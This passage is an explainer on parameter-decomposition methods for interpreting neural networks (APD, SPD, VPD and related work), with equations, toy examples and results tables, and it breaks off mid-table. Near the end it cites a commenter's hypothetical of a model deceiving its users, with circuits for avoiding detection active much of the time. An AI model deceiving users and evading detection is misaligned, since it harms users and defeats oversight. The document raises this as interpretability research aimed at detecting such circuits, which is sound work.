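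The minimality and simplicity losses come from the principle of minimum description length, which is to choose the shortest accurate description. Here, the description lists which parts the network used on each input and how strongly. Naming one of *C* parts takes log<sub>2</sub> *C* bits, and recording its strength takes α bits for each unit of rank. With 1,024 parts and α = 8, a rank-one part takes 18 bits whenever an input uses it. Two rank-one parts used together take 36 bits, but merging them into one rank-two part reduces this to 26, because there is only one name to write. On an input that needs only one of the two, the merged part still takes 26 bits, while a separate part would take 18. In this example, merging shortens the overall description if at least 44 per cent of the inputs that use either part use both. Raising α to 20 moves the threshold to 67 per cent, so α controls how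 finely the network is split. At zero, everything merges back into the original network, and at very high values every part has rank one.

APD only approximates the strict test, as the *diag*(2, 3) example shows. On the input (1, 0), the attributions are 1.41 for diag(2, 0), 0.71 each for *D* and −*D*, and 0 for diag(0, 3). If *k* is 1, APD keeps only diag(2, 0) and gets the right output. On (0, 1), it keeps only diag(0, 3) and is right again. The parts add up to *W*, and the simplicity loss covers only selected parts, so on these two inputs none of the losses penalizes the spurious pair, *D* and −*D*.

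### How APD did on networks with known parts

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they knew what mechanisms to expect. The simplest was Elhage and colleagues' toy model with five features in two dimensions. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so a correct decomposition has one part per column. The parts APD found pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), but they were only 89 per cent of the correct length. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the figures were 0.996 and 94 per cent. Braun and colleagues suspect that the parts shrink because the simplicity loss, which makes parts smaller, conflicts with the minimality loss.

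A harder test used a network that computed *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each neuron had to serve several of the functions. APD started with 130 parts, because some always fall out of use during training, and it found a part for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues then repeatedly ablated half of the parts. When they kept the parts responsible for the active inputs, the output usually changed little. When they ablated those parts as well, the error rose sharply. Some parts also helped compute a second function, more often when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

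APD did worse on a network that the researchers had built by hand to compute four trigonometric functions, with separate neurons for each. Minor changes to the settings led to very different results. The researchers picked the decomposition they show from many runs, and even in that one, some weights ended up in the wrong part. They suggest that APD may have done worse because this network was not trained.

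The most troublesome setting was *k*. In the 100-function network, each input is active 1 per cent of the time, so one function is in use on average, but the number varies from batch to batch. Setting *k* = 1 matches this average, but some batches then use more functions than the number of parts APD can activate, which rewards parts that perform two functions. Braun and colleagues therefore used 1.28, but most batches could then activate more parts than they needed, and APD spread single functions over several parts. For a real language model, nobody knows the right value.

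APD's memory use was another obstacle. Each part is as large as the network, so splitting a network of a million weights into 1,000 parts requires storing a billion numbers. In the worst case, memory grows with the square of the number of weights. Braun and colleagues considered APD suitable only for toy models.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

APD uses gradients to judge its parts. Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) makes the gradients themselves the thing to decompose. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, start by pairing each input with another drawn at random. They measure the difference *D* between the network's two outputs and compute its gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would move the first output towards or away from the second. They then look for a set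 of low-rank directions in weight space from which a few at a time can rebuild any such gradient:

$$\nabla_W D \approx V^{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V^{\text{in}}\,\nabla_W D$$

From right to left, *V*<sup>in</sup> scores how strongly each direction is present in the gradient, Λ keeps the highest 10 per cent of scores across the batch and sets the rest to zero, and *V*<sup>out</sup> turns the remaining scores back into a gradient. Training adjusts *V*<sup>in</sup> and *V*<sup>out</sup> to reduce the error.

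L3D found one direction for each feature in the five-feature toy model, although the reconstructed gradients had an error of 19 per cent. A variant with ten inputs produced weighted sums of them, so different circuits had to share the same weights. The error was 6.4 per cent, and the directions gave good estimates of the true coefficients (*r*<sup>2</sup> = 0.92). In a deeper network that squared five inputs, each direction again matched one input, but the error was 32 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to keeping only 10 per cent of the scores when there were only five directions.

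They also tried L3D on one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories. Most of the 100 directions seemed to have a recognisable role, such as completing "Once upon a time" or supplying "you" after "Thank", but the error was 40 per cent and they inferred the roles by reading the most affected examples. In an image classifier, the error was lower, at 23 per cent, but the directions were harder to interpret and 40 per cent of them were never used.

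L3D's directions are ways of changing the network, and they need not add up to its weights. Reversing a direction's sign does not change its meaning. Such directions may be enough for fine-tuning a single behaviour, a use that Chrisman and colleagues propose but did not test, but they are a weaker account of what the weights contain. A gradient also describes only small changes, whereas ablation removes a part entirely. In the squaring network, large moves along one direction began to affect unrelated outputs, though far less than the intended one. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that gradients work this well because large networks have more weights than they need, and they note that a future training method might not leave these extra weights.

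### Random masks and causal importance

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces SPD, which keeps APD's goals but changes most of the method. The two methods differ in what they use as parts, how they identify the parts needed for a given input, and how they test whether those are the right parts.

Instead of parts as large as the network, SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

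$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

A subcomponent of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix takes 2,000 numbers to specify, compared with a million for the full matrix. A mechanism that has a rank above one or spans several layers will appear as several subcomponents, which someone has to group afterwards.

SPD also uses neither *k* nor gradient attributions, which are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a part. Instead, it trains a separate function to predict the causal importance of each subcomponent on each input, a number *g* from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means the subcomponent must be kept in full, and 0 means ablating it by any amount should make no difference. In SPD this function is a set of very small networks, one per subcomponent. Each takes as input a single number that measures how strongly the activations point along that subcomponent's reading direction.

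To test the predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where *r<sub>c</sub>* is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask can therefore fall anywhere between *g<sub>c</sub>* and 1. If the importance is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If it is 0.6, SPD may remove up to 40 per cent of the subcomponent, and if it is 0, any amount. The network then runs with these masked weights, and the training program compares its output with the original.

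The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\sum_c g_c^{\,p}.$$

The faithfulness loss again keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The reconstruction loss measures how much the masks change the output. The layerwise loss does the same with masks on one layer at a time, because masking every layer at once gives a noisy signal. The last term penalises importance, with *p* a positive constant. Without this penalty, the importance function could output 1 for every subcomponent without raising the other losses. The penalty pushes each importance down unless lowering it would let the masks damage the output.

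These losses remove the spurious pair in the *diag*(2, 3) example. If *D* and −*D* both have an importance of 0, the first output on (1, 0) becomes 2 + *m* − *m*′, where *m* and *m*′ are their random masks. The average squared error is 1/6. Raising both importances to 1 would eliminate this error but would add 2 to the sum in the importance term. Shrinking both components to zero eliminates the error without adding to the importance term, and the components still sum to *W*.

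### Better recovery, and a disagreement about the answer

SPD matched or improved on APD in every toy network that both methods decomposed. In the table, "direction" is the average cosine similarity with the correct columns, and "length" is the size of the parts relative to those columns.

| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Direction 0.998, length 0.893 | Direction 1.000, length 0.993 |
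| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Direction 0.996, length 0.935 | Direction 1.000, length 1.010 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, with an extra identity layer | Failed | Direction 1.000, length 0.992 |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | A part for each function, some sharing work | A subcomponent of the input matrix for each function |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, two layers | More parts doing two jobs | As with one layer, but sensitive to the random starting point |
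| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | Struggled | As with two layers |

The shrinkage disappeared because SPD penalises a subcomponent's predicted importance, not its size. Predicting an importance slightly too low does little harm. A value of 0.95 only allows up to 5 per cent of the subcomponent to be removed, and the subcomponent itself keeps its full length.

The network with an identity layer is a test for feature splitting, where a decomposition with more capacity breaks one general feature into many narrow ones. The identity layer outputs its two inputs unchanged. A transcoder, a wide and sparsely active substitute trained to imitate a layer, could keep dividing this operation into finer cases as it grew. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the layer and used two, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. Splitting a needed subcomponent into two equal halves would double its importance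 penalty, because both halves would then be needed for the same input.

The result for the 100-function network is less clear. Its MLP has an input matrix, which feeds the neurons, and an output matrix, which carries their results onwards. APD split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on nearly every input, which amounts to a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a poor choice of *k*. SPD's version reproduces the original computation more cleanly. But they did not know beforehand which answer to expect, so for this matrix they could only compare the two decompositions with each other, not with a known correct one.

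SPD's decomposition also depends on β<sub>3</sub>, the weight of the importance penalty. When Bushnaq and colleagues set it too low, a single function used many subcomponents of the input matrix. When they set it too high, the output matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per function, as it had with APD, and reconstruction got worse. They describe SPD as much less sensitive to β<sub>3</sub> than APD is to *k*, and the rise in reconstruction error gives some warning of a bad value. In a network with unknown mechanisms, though, researchers would have to rely largely on that warning.

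### Searching for the most damaging masks

Random masks can miss errors that are small but numerous. Suppose a decomposition of the matrix diag(2, 3) includes 100 spurious pairs, each made of diag(0.1, 0) and its negative, all with an importance of 0. Under random masks their effects mostly cancel, and the first output for the input (1, 0) typically moves by about 0.4. If we keep every positive member and remove every negative one, it moves by 10. Random sampling will almost never produce that combination, so training does little to remove these pairs.

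Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in April 2026, looks for such combinations deliberately. It adjusts the masks by gradient ascent, in small steps that each increase the output error, while keeping every mask between *g* and 1. Training then changes the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the error. A search like this finds bad combinations without any guarantee of finding the worst one. VPD also keeps the random masks, and both kinds enter a loss of the same form:

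$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked-recon}}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{original output on }x_b,\ \text{masked output on }x_b\big)$$

In words, this is the average KL divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities over a batch of *B* inputs.

VPD also deals with whatever the subcomponents leave out. In SPD their sum only approximates the original matrix. VPD defines the remainder

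$$\Delta = W-\sum_{c}\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

and treats it as one more part, so the total is exact. The remainder's importance is always 0, which means that the output should survive its removal on every input. If the subcomponents of *diag*(2, 3) were diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 2.9), the remainder would be diag(0, 0.1). Masking it would move the second output on (0, 1) between 2.9 and 3, and the reconstruction losses would push the missing 0.1 back into a subcomponent. Because the remainder can have a high rank and could hide a complicated computation, VPD adds a penalty on its squared size.

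VPD also changes the importance function. In SPD, each subcomponent has its own small network, which can detect that the subcomponent is responding strongly but not whether a later layer will discard the result. VPD instead uses a single transformer that takes in the activations entering all the decomposed matrices, at all token positions, and predicts every importance together. The mask range limits how much of the original model's work this more capable network can do through its choice of masks. Any mask value between *g* and 1 has to give the right output, so fine adjustments to the masks can't carry much information.

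With these changes, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with 67 million weights. The complete loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}}=\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The adversarial and stochastic terms are the reconstruction losses for the two kinds of masks, and the last term is the penalty on the remainder. To see what the importance and frequency terms do, let *n<sub>c</sub>* be the total use of subcomponent *c* in a batch of *N* token positions, found by adding up *g<sub>c</sub><sup>p</sup>* over all of them. Then

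$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}=\frac1N\sum_c n_c,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}=\frac1N\sum_c n_c\log_2(1+n_c).$$

The importance loss measures how many subcomponents are needed at the average position. The frequency loss penalizes each use of a subcomponent more heavily if that subcomponent is used often. SPD had no frequency loss, but VPD needs one because a rank-one matrix is not always simple.

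### Low rank is not the same as simple

Two unrelated circuits can add up to one rank-one matrix. Suppose that one circuit copies the first input to the first neuron, and another copies the second input to the same neuron:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The sum reads from the direction (1, 1) and writes to (1, 0), so it still has rank one. If the two inputs never occur together, each input needs one subcomponent whether or not we split the matrix, so the importance loss is the same. None of SPD's other losses favours the split.

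Bushnaq and colleagues describe a larger case, a theoretical network in which 64 rank-one circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits form groups of eight that start from, or lead to, exactly the same neurons. The eight circuits in a group add up to a single rank-one matrix, so a decomposition could stop at eight subcomponents, each covering eight circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs of this in practice, where some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along the reading direction and another when they pointed strongly against it.

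The frequency loss separates such circuits. If a batch uses each of the eight circuits in a group once, a single merged subcomponent is used eight times and contributes 8 × log<sub>2</sub> 9, or about 25. Eight separate subcomponents contribute 1 × log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 each, for a total of 8. The importance loss is the same in both cases. The frequency loss also doesn't reward splitting a mechanism whose parts always work together. Two halves that are each used eight times would contribute about 51 in total, compared with 25 for the whole mechanism.

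But frequency is also a proxy for simplicity. The matrix with 1, 1 in its top row might be two circuits that share a neuron, or a single mechanism that adds two numbers. The frequency loss favours splitting the matrix if the two inputs never occur together in the training data, and keeping it whole if they always do. The weights are identical in both cases, so the loss measures how the network uses the matrix on the training data rather than how much machinery the matrix contains. Bushnaq and colleagues say that there are probably several ways to optimise for simplicity and that they are not confident theirs is the best.

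APD's measure has a different weakness. It adds up ranks layer by layer, so a computation spread over two layers can look more complicated than the same computation in one. SPD and VPD avoid this sum by using rank-one subcomponents, but they leave the question of simplicity to a later step, when someone decides which subcomponents belong together. This was easy for the toy networks because the researchers could see the groups. For larger models, VPD includes a clustering procedure, again based on description length, that merges subcomponents that are often used together. Researchers still set the resolution by hand, through α.

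Grouping subcomponents only after training also affects the ablation tests. If two subcomponents belong to one mechanism, it should be enough to switch them off together by the same amount. VPD scales them independently during training, so it may reject a decomposition for failing on combinations that would never arise if the mechanism were a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this causes serious problems in practice, and suggest that later methods could form the groups during training.

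## What has weight decomposition shown in a language model?

VPD has split a small language model into about 10,000 rank-one subcomponents, of which only around 200 are rated as needed at a typical token position. Many of the subcomponents respond to a recognisable kind of text, and Bushnaq and colleagues used them to trace part of how the model closes a bracket. But with only the needed subcomponents switched on, the model performs no better than it did early in its training. Ablating supposedly unneeded subcomponents can also ruin the output, though it takes a long search to find ablations that do.

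### Ten thousand subcomponents

The model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which Bushnaq and colleagues trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. About 28 million of these weights are in 24 matrices, six per layer, with four for attention and two for the MLP block. VPD decomposed only these matrices. The other weights convert tokens into activations and the final activations into predictions.

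VPD used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, counting those with an average causal importance above one in a million. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each token position. Writing out 205 subcomponents takes at most 790,000 numbers, compared with 28 million for the full matrices. The second layer used 848 subcomponents, while the fourth used 3,472.

The published dimensions of the network that picks out the 205 imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model. This network isn't part of the resulting explanation, but someone has to train it, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger networks of this kind.

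### Why a small rise in loss matters

If VPD has found the right parts, the model should work almost as well with only the needed ones switched on. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss on new text under several kinds of masks, leaving out the remainder Δ each time. They also reported the compute ratio, the fraction of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

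| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Compute ratio (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3 |
| All, with masks equal to their importance | 2.99 | 9.4 |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the loss by 0.23, a small increase that cancels the improvement from the last 88.2 per cent of training. The first 11.8 per cent had already brought the loss down to 2.94 from roughly 10.8, the loss of a model that gives equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary. The increase lowers the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) from 6.7 to 5.3 per cent.

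A compute ratio of 11.8 per cent doesn't mean that 88.2 per cent of the model's knowledge is lost. Still, the gains from late in training could matter for editing and removing knowledge if they include rare facts that the model learned only after seeing a lot of text.

Random masks do better than keeping only the needed subcomponents, because on average they leave half of each unneeded one in place. So the subcomponents with zero importance do contribute something together. Bushnaq and colleagues say it would have been trivial to train VPD to do almost perfectly with only the needed subcomponents. They chose not to, because a decomposition can score well on that test without capturing the model's computation, as the lookup table does.

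They also compare these results with the dictionary of 16 million directions for GPT-4. That dictionary had a compute ratio of 10 per cent when it replaced a single layer, while VPD's ratio was between 8 and 27 per cent with every layer decomposed. The comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well, and GPT-4 is so much larger that the comparison gives little evidence of how VPD would perform on it.

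### Longer searches find worse masks

During training, VPD searches for damaging masks only a few steps at a time. To evaluate the result, Bushnaq and colleagues ran new, longer searches. The table shows how far the masks these searches found moved the output from the original.

| Steps in the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

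After 20 steps, the masked model's text still made some sense. By 160 steps, the search had produced a model that gave high probability to the wrong tokens. It did much worse than a model that gives every token the same probability, whose divergence can't exceed 10.8.

Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust, and they think a better search during training could achieve this. Without enough robustness, explanations of single sentences may not combine into an explanation of the model. But they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose a network in superposition contains 400 idle circuits, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01 from some output at random. Their effects mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.2 in either direction. A search that removes only the circuits with negative effects leaves about 200 positive ones, which together add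 about 2 to the output, even though most people would still say that the network was not using those circuits.

To limit this problem, the evaluation applied the same mask settings to all 128 passages in a batch. Settings that exploit noise in one passage should do little harm in the others, so the high divergences probably at least partly reflect real flaws in the decomposition. However, the search could adjust nearly 39,000 settings and may have partly fitted them to the batch.

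Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations people would perform in practice. Someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology would switch off the subcomponents used for biology, and that choice is unlikely to match the noise on unrelated text by chance. A decomposition that survives such ablations could be useful even if a deliberate search can break it.

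### Transcoders as a rival

A per-layer transcoder is trained to approximate the output of one MLP block from the block's input. It multiplies the input by a wide matrix to get thousands of numbers, keeps the largest few and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to get the approximate output. Each of the thousands of numbers corresponds to a unit with its own reading and writing directions. In a cross-layer transcoder, a unit reads from one layer but can write to the outputs of several MLP blocks, so a single unit can represent a feature that per-layer transcoders would have to represent again in each layer.

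Bushnaq and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder with about 4,000 and 32,000 units, and compared them with VPD by replacing all four MLP blocks at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than either kind. This held whether they counted active parts per matrix or transcoder, active parts per MLP output, or the total number of weights in the active parts.

However, VPD had been trained to preserve the model's final output, which the test measured, while these transcoders had been trained to copy the activations in each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to preserve the final output too, VPD no longer did better in every comparison. The results then depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations, received activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders, or was the only replacement in the model.

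| Method | Rise in loss when connected as in training | Rise in loss when connected differently |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained one at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

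Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing what each MLP block does. That seems right, but VPD also had an advantage because its training masks random selections of matrices, which covers roughly all three arrangements. A transcoder trained on a mixture of the three would be a fairer comparison, but the test didn't include one. VPD's loss also rose more here than the 0.23 in the whole-model test, even though that test masked the attention matrices as well, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

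### Coherent examples and unused capacity

Intruder detection tests whether the inputs that activate a part have something in common. A language model receives several of these inputs and one that doesn't activate the part, and has to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained to copy activations, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

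This result depends on ignoring importances below 0.1, because VPD scored much worse when those were included. Bushnaq and colleagues defend the cut-off by noting that dropping the low values raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a short label covers everything a subcomponent does. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a follow-up by one of VPD's developers, reports that reversing one of the same model's subcomponents, whose label mentioned only German, made the model worse at Italian as well. A closer look showed that the subcomponent was not purely German.

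VPD has a clearer advantage on feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the 9,972 figure), and the loss and the number needed per token changed little. In the transcoders, the number of units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

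The difference arises because VPD's masks penalize artificially narrow subcomponents, whereas transcoders have no such penalty. These subcomponents would interfere with one another when partly switched on, like the parts of the lookup table.

Bushnaq and colleagues also checked whether parts from a small decomposition had several close matches in a larger one. In the per-layer transcoders, 57 per cent of the units in the smaller version had more than one match in the larger, compared with 2.7 per cent for VPD. This is weaker evidence than the flat count, because decompositions that agree poorly would also have few multiple matches, and VPD's agreement between runs is only moderate.

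SPD had seemed to split parts when the importance penalty was too high, as in the output matrix of the 100-function network. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this to a mathematical error that let masks fall slightly below zero. Fixing the error removed most of the splitting.

### One attention pattern across several heads

VPD can also decompose attention, which has been difficult for transcoders. Many language models have a previous-token head, an attention head that attends mostly to the token just before the current one. This model has one in its second layer, but other heads in the same layer do something similar to a lesser degree. The decomposition suggests that much of this behaviour comes from one pair of subcomponents that the heads share.

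For each head, one matrix turns the current token's activations into a query, and another turns each earlier token's activations into a key. The product of a query and a key gives a score, and a higher score brings more attention. Because VPD writes both matrices as sums of subcomponents, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair. Leaving out a constant factor, the score in head *h* between the current position *t* and an earlier position *s* is

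$$\text{score}_h(t,s)=\sum_{c,c'}\big(\mathbf v_c\cdot\mathbf x_t\big)\,\big(\mathbf u_c^{h}\cdot R_{t-s}\,\mathbf u_{c'}^{h}\big)\,\big(\mathbf v_{c'}\cdot\mathbf x_s\big).$$

The first bracket measures how strongly the current token activates query subcomponent *c*, and the last measures how strongly the earlier token activates key subcomponent *c*′. The middle bracket is the strength of the connection between the two subcomponents in that head. It depends on how far apart the tokens are, which the model encodes with the rotation *R*.

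For example, suppose the two activations are 2 and 3. If the connection in one head is 1 for neighbouring tokens and 0.1 for tokens ten places apart, the pair adds 6 to the score for a neighbour and 0.6 to the score for the distant token. In another head with a connection half as strong, the pair adds 3 and 0.3. The same two subcomponents can therefore produce the same pattern in several heads.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent was needed at 96.7 per cent of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8 per cent. In several heads, their connection was strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been high. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference. The heads seem to copy different information from those tokens, although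 the evidence for this is weak.

The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. A rank-one part therefore does not always have a single function, since this query subcomponent contributes to different behaviours depending on which key subcomponent it is paired with.

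### Closing a bracket

Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" as the next token with probability 0.547. To find which subcomponents this depends on, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the decomposition and learned new importance values for this one prediction, keeping as few subcomponents as possible. Fourteen subcomponents were enough with lenient masks, which switch off everything unneeded, but 158 remained with adversarial masks, which can switch unneeded subcomponents back on in damaging combinations.

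The 14 subcomponents suggest that the first layer's MLP block processes "<", attention in the third layer copies the result to the position of "v", and the MLP blocks in the third and fourth layers use it to make ">" more likely. This account is partly right. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the two MLP subcomponents with the most influence on ">", the model shifted its predictions towards other closing marks such as ")". They also ablated the attention outputs that appeared in the larger set.

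| Ablated in the full model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| One MLP subcomponent in the third layer | 0.243 |
| One MLP subcomponent in the fourth layer | 0.158 |
| Both of these MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |
| Attention outputs in the second layer | 0.015 |
| Attention outputs in the third layer | 0.02 |
| Attention outputs in the fourth layer, except one needed for general scaling | 0.498 |

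The simple account omits the second layer's attention, which is essential. In the larger set of 158, this layer carries information about "<" forward to "v", using both the recent-token pair and the punctuation pair. That information then helps trigger a third-layer query for an opening bracket or similar mark, so the two attention layers work partly in sequence. Without the third layer's contribution, the model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer identifies which kind, and the probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279.

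None of these queries seemed to depend on the comma, so Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether the model would also predict a closing bracket straight after "u". It did, with ">" as its top prediction at a probability of 0.119. This is a small point in favour of the account, since the researchers drew a testable prediction about the model from the same subcomponents.

Lenient masks are misleading because they switch off everything that would favour a different answer. After "The princess lost", the full model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents raised this to 0.895 under lenient masks, which makes the rest of the model seem to hurt the prediction. With the same six under adversarial masks, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents gave 0.443 under adversarial masks, but was still incomplete.

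Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem probably affects much of the research on subnetworks. The weight masks used by Csordás and colleagues and by Lepori and colleagues are lenient in this sense. Such masks can still show that some weights are sufficient for a task, but the size of a subnetwork that passes a lenient test is weak evidence of how much of the network normally takes part.

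The figure of 158 may not be exact either. With only one prompt, the search for damaging masks can't use the same settings across many texts, so it can exploit noise more easily. Bushnaq and colleagues limited this by letting the search adjust only the subcomponents VPD had already marked as needed somewhere in the prompt.

### Why tracing influence is not enough

The 14 and the 158 subcomponents each form an attribution graph, in which lines show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on that prompt. The strength of a line from *c*′ to *c* is

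$$\text{attr}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\,g_{c'},$$

where *a* is a subcomponent's activation and *g* its causal importance. The star means that the gradient ignores routes through other subcomponents, so only direct influence counts.

Nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph. It may show that two subcomponents both influenced a third, but not whether the third needs both or just one, or how it would respond if they were twice as strong. A full account would replace each line with a rule for calculating the result.

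Gradients can also misjudge the influence itself. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0. The first token receives 99.995 per cent of the attention, and small changes to its score barely affect this. The gradient method therefore estimates that reducing the score of 10 to 0 would lower the first token's share by about 0.05 percentage points. The share would actually fall to 50 per cent, because the two scores would then be equal.

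The MLP blocks pose the harder problem because many subcomponents can feed the same neuron, and its nonlinear function mixes their effects. In principle, every combination could behave differently. In an early analysis, Bushnaq and colleagues found that many of the strong interactions either were between subcomponents that they had clustered together or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly everything. If this holds, it might be possible to give a manageable account of the computation. But their measure was crude and didn't test how much any interaction affects the output.

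### Other approaches and outside checks

CODEC (contribution decomposition) comes from a different group. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should look at how hidden neurons affect the output, which activations alone can't reveal. For example, a neuron with an activation of 5 contributes nothing if its weight to the output is 0, while a neuron with an activation of 1 and a weight of −3 lowers the output by 3.

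CODEC uses a sparse autoencoder to express the contributions of all the hidden neurons as combinations of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern is a set of neurons that push the output in a particular way. In image classifiers, Melander and colleagues found that contributions became sparser and varied in more independent ways from layer to layer, and that positive and negative effects on the output became less correlated. Manipulating the patterns gave them more control over the classifiers' outputs. They also used the method to show how intermediate neurons combine their effects in models of the retina.

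CODEC's results support the general idea that a network's parts are easier to find by looking at their effects. But they don't confirm VPD's results, because CODEC divides up contributions rather than weights, and Melander and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and retina models, not language models.

No independent replication of VPD seems to have been published. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, by Vigouroux and Sharkey, comes closest, but Sharkey also helped develop VPD. Their version finds only the parts that process chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large, complicated remainder. They report that it recovers reproducible and mechanistically faithful circuits from language models trained on the Pile. They also describe fully decomposing large models as costly and risky because of the computing power it requires. Bushnaq and colleagues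 were more optimistic when they announced VPD, calling the general approach more or less ready for models people care about.

Another objection, from a reader's comment on that announcement, is that VPD favours parts that matter on only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth finding may be active on many. The commenter gives the example of a model that is deceiving its users, whose circuits for avoiding detection might be active much of the time. VPD can find parts that are almost always needed, as the recent-token pair shows. But its frequency loss could break up a widely used circuit if different texts use different pieces of it, and nobody has yet tested VPD on a model with a known circuit of that kind.

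## Would a second run find the same parts?

VPD starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same network may find different parts. The decomposition is identifiable if the data and the criteria allow only one, but if they allow several, two runs can differ without either being wrong. In toy networks with known mechanisms, SPD usually recovered the expected parts almost exactly. In language models, separate runs agree much better than chance but far from perfectly, and sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Imperfect training may explain some of the disagreement, but some networks have more than one good split.

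### One matrix, many splits

The two-dimensional identity matrix, which outputs its input unchanged, is enough to show the problem. It is the sum of two rank-one parts in more than one way:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

In the standard split, one part copies the horizontal coordinate and the other copies the vertical one. Rotating that pair by 45 degrees gives the other split, where one part copies the component along (1, 1) and the other copies the component along (1, −1). The parts in each split add up exactly to the matrix, and all four parts have rank one, so we can choose between the splits only by looking at the inputs.

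The input (1, 0) requires only the horizontal part of the standard split. It requires both parts of the rotated split, which output (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), because removing either one changes the answer.

| Inputs in the data | Parts needed per input, standard split | Parts needed per input, rotated split |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
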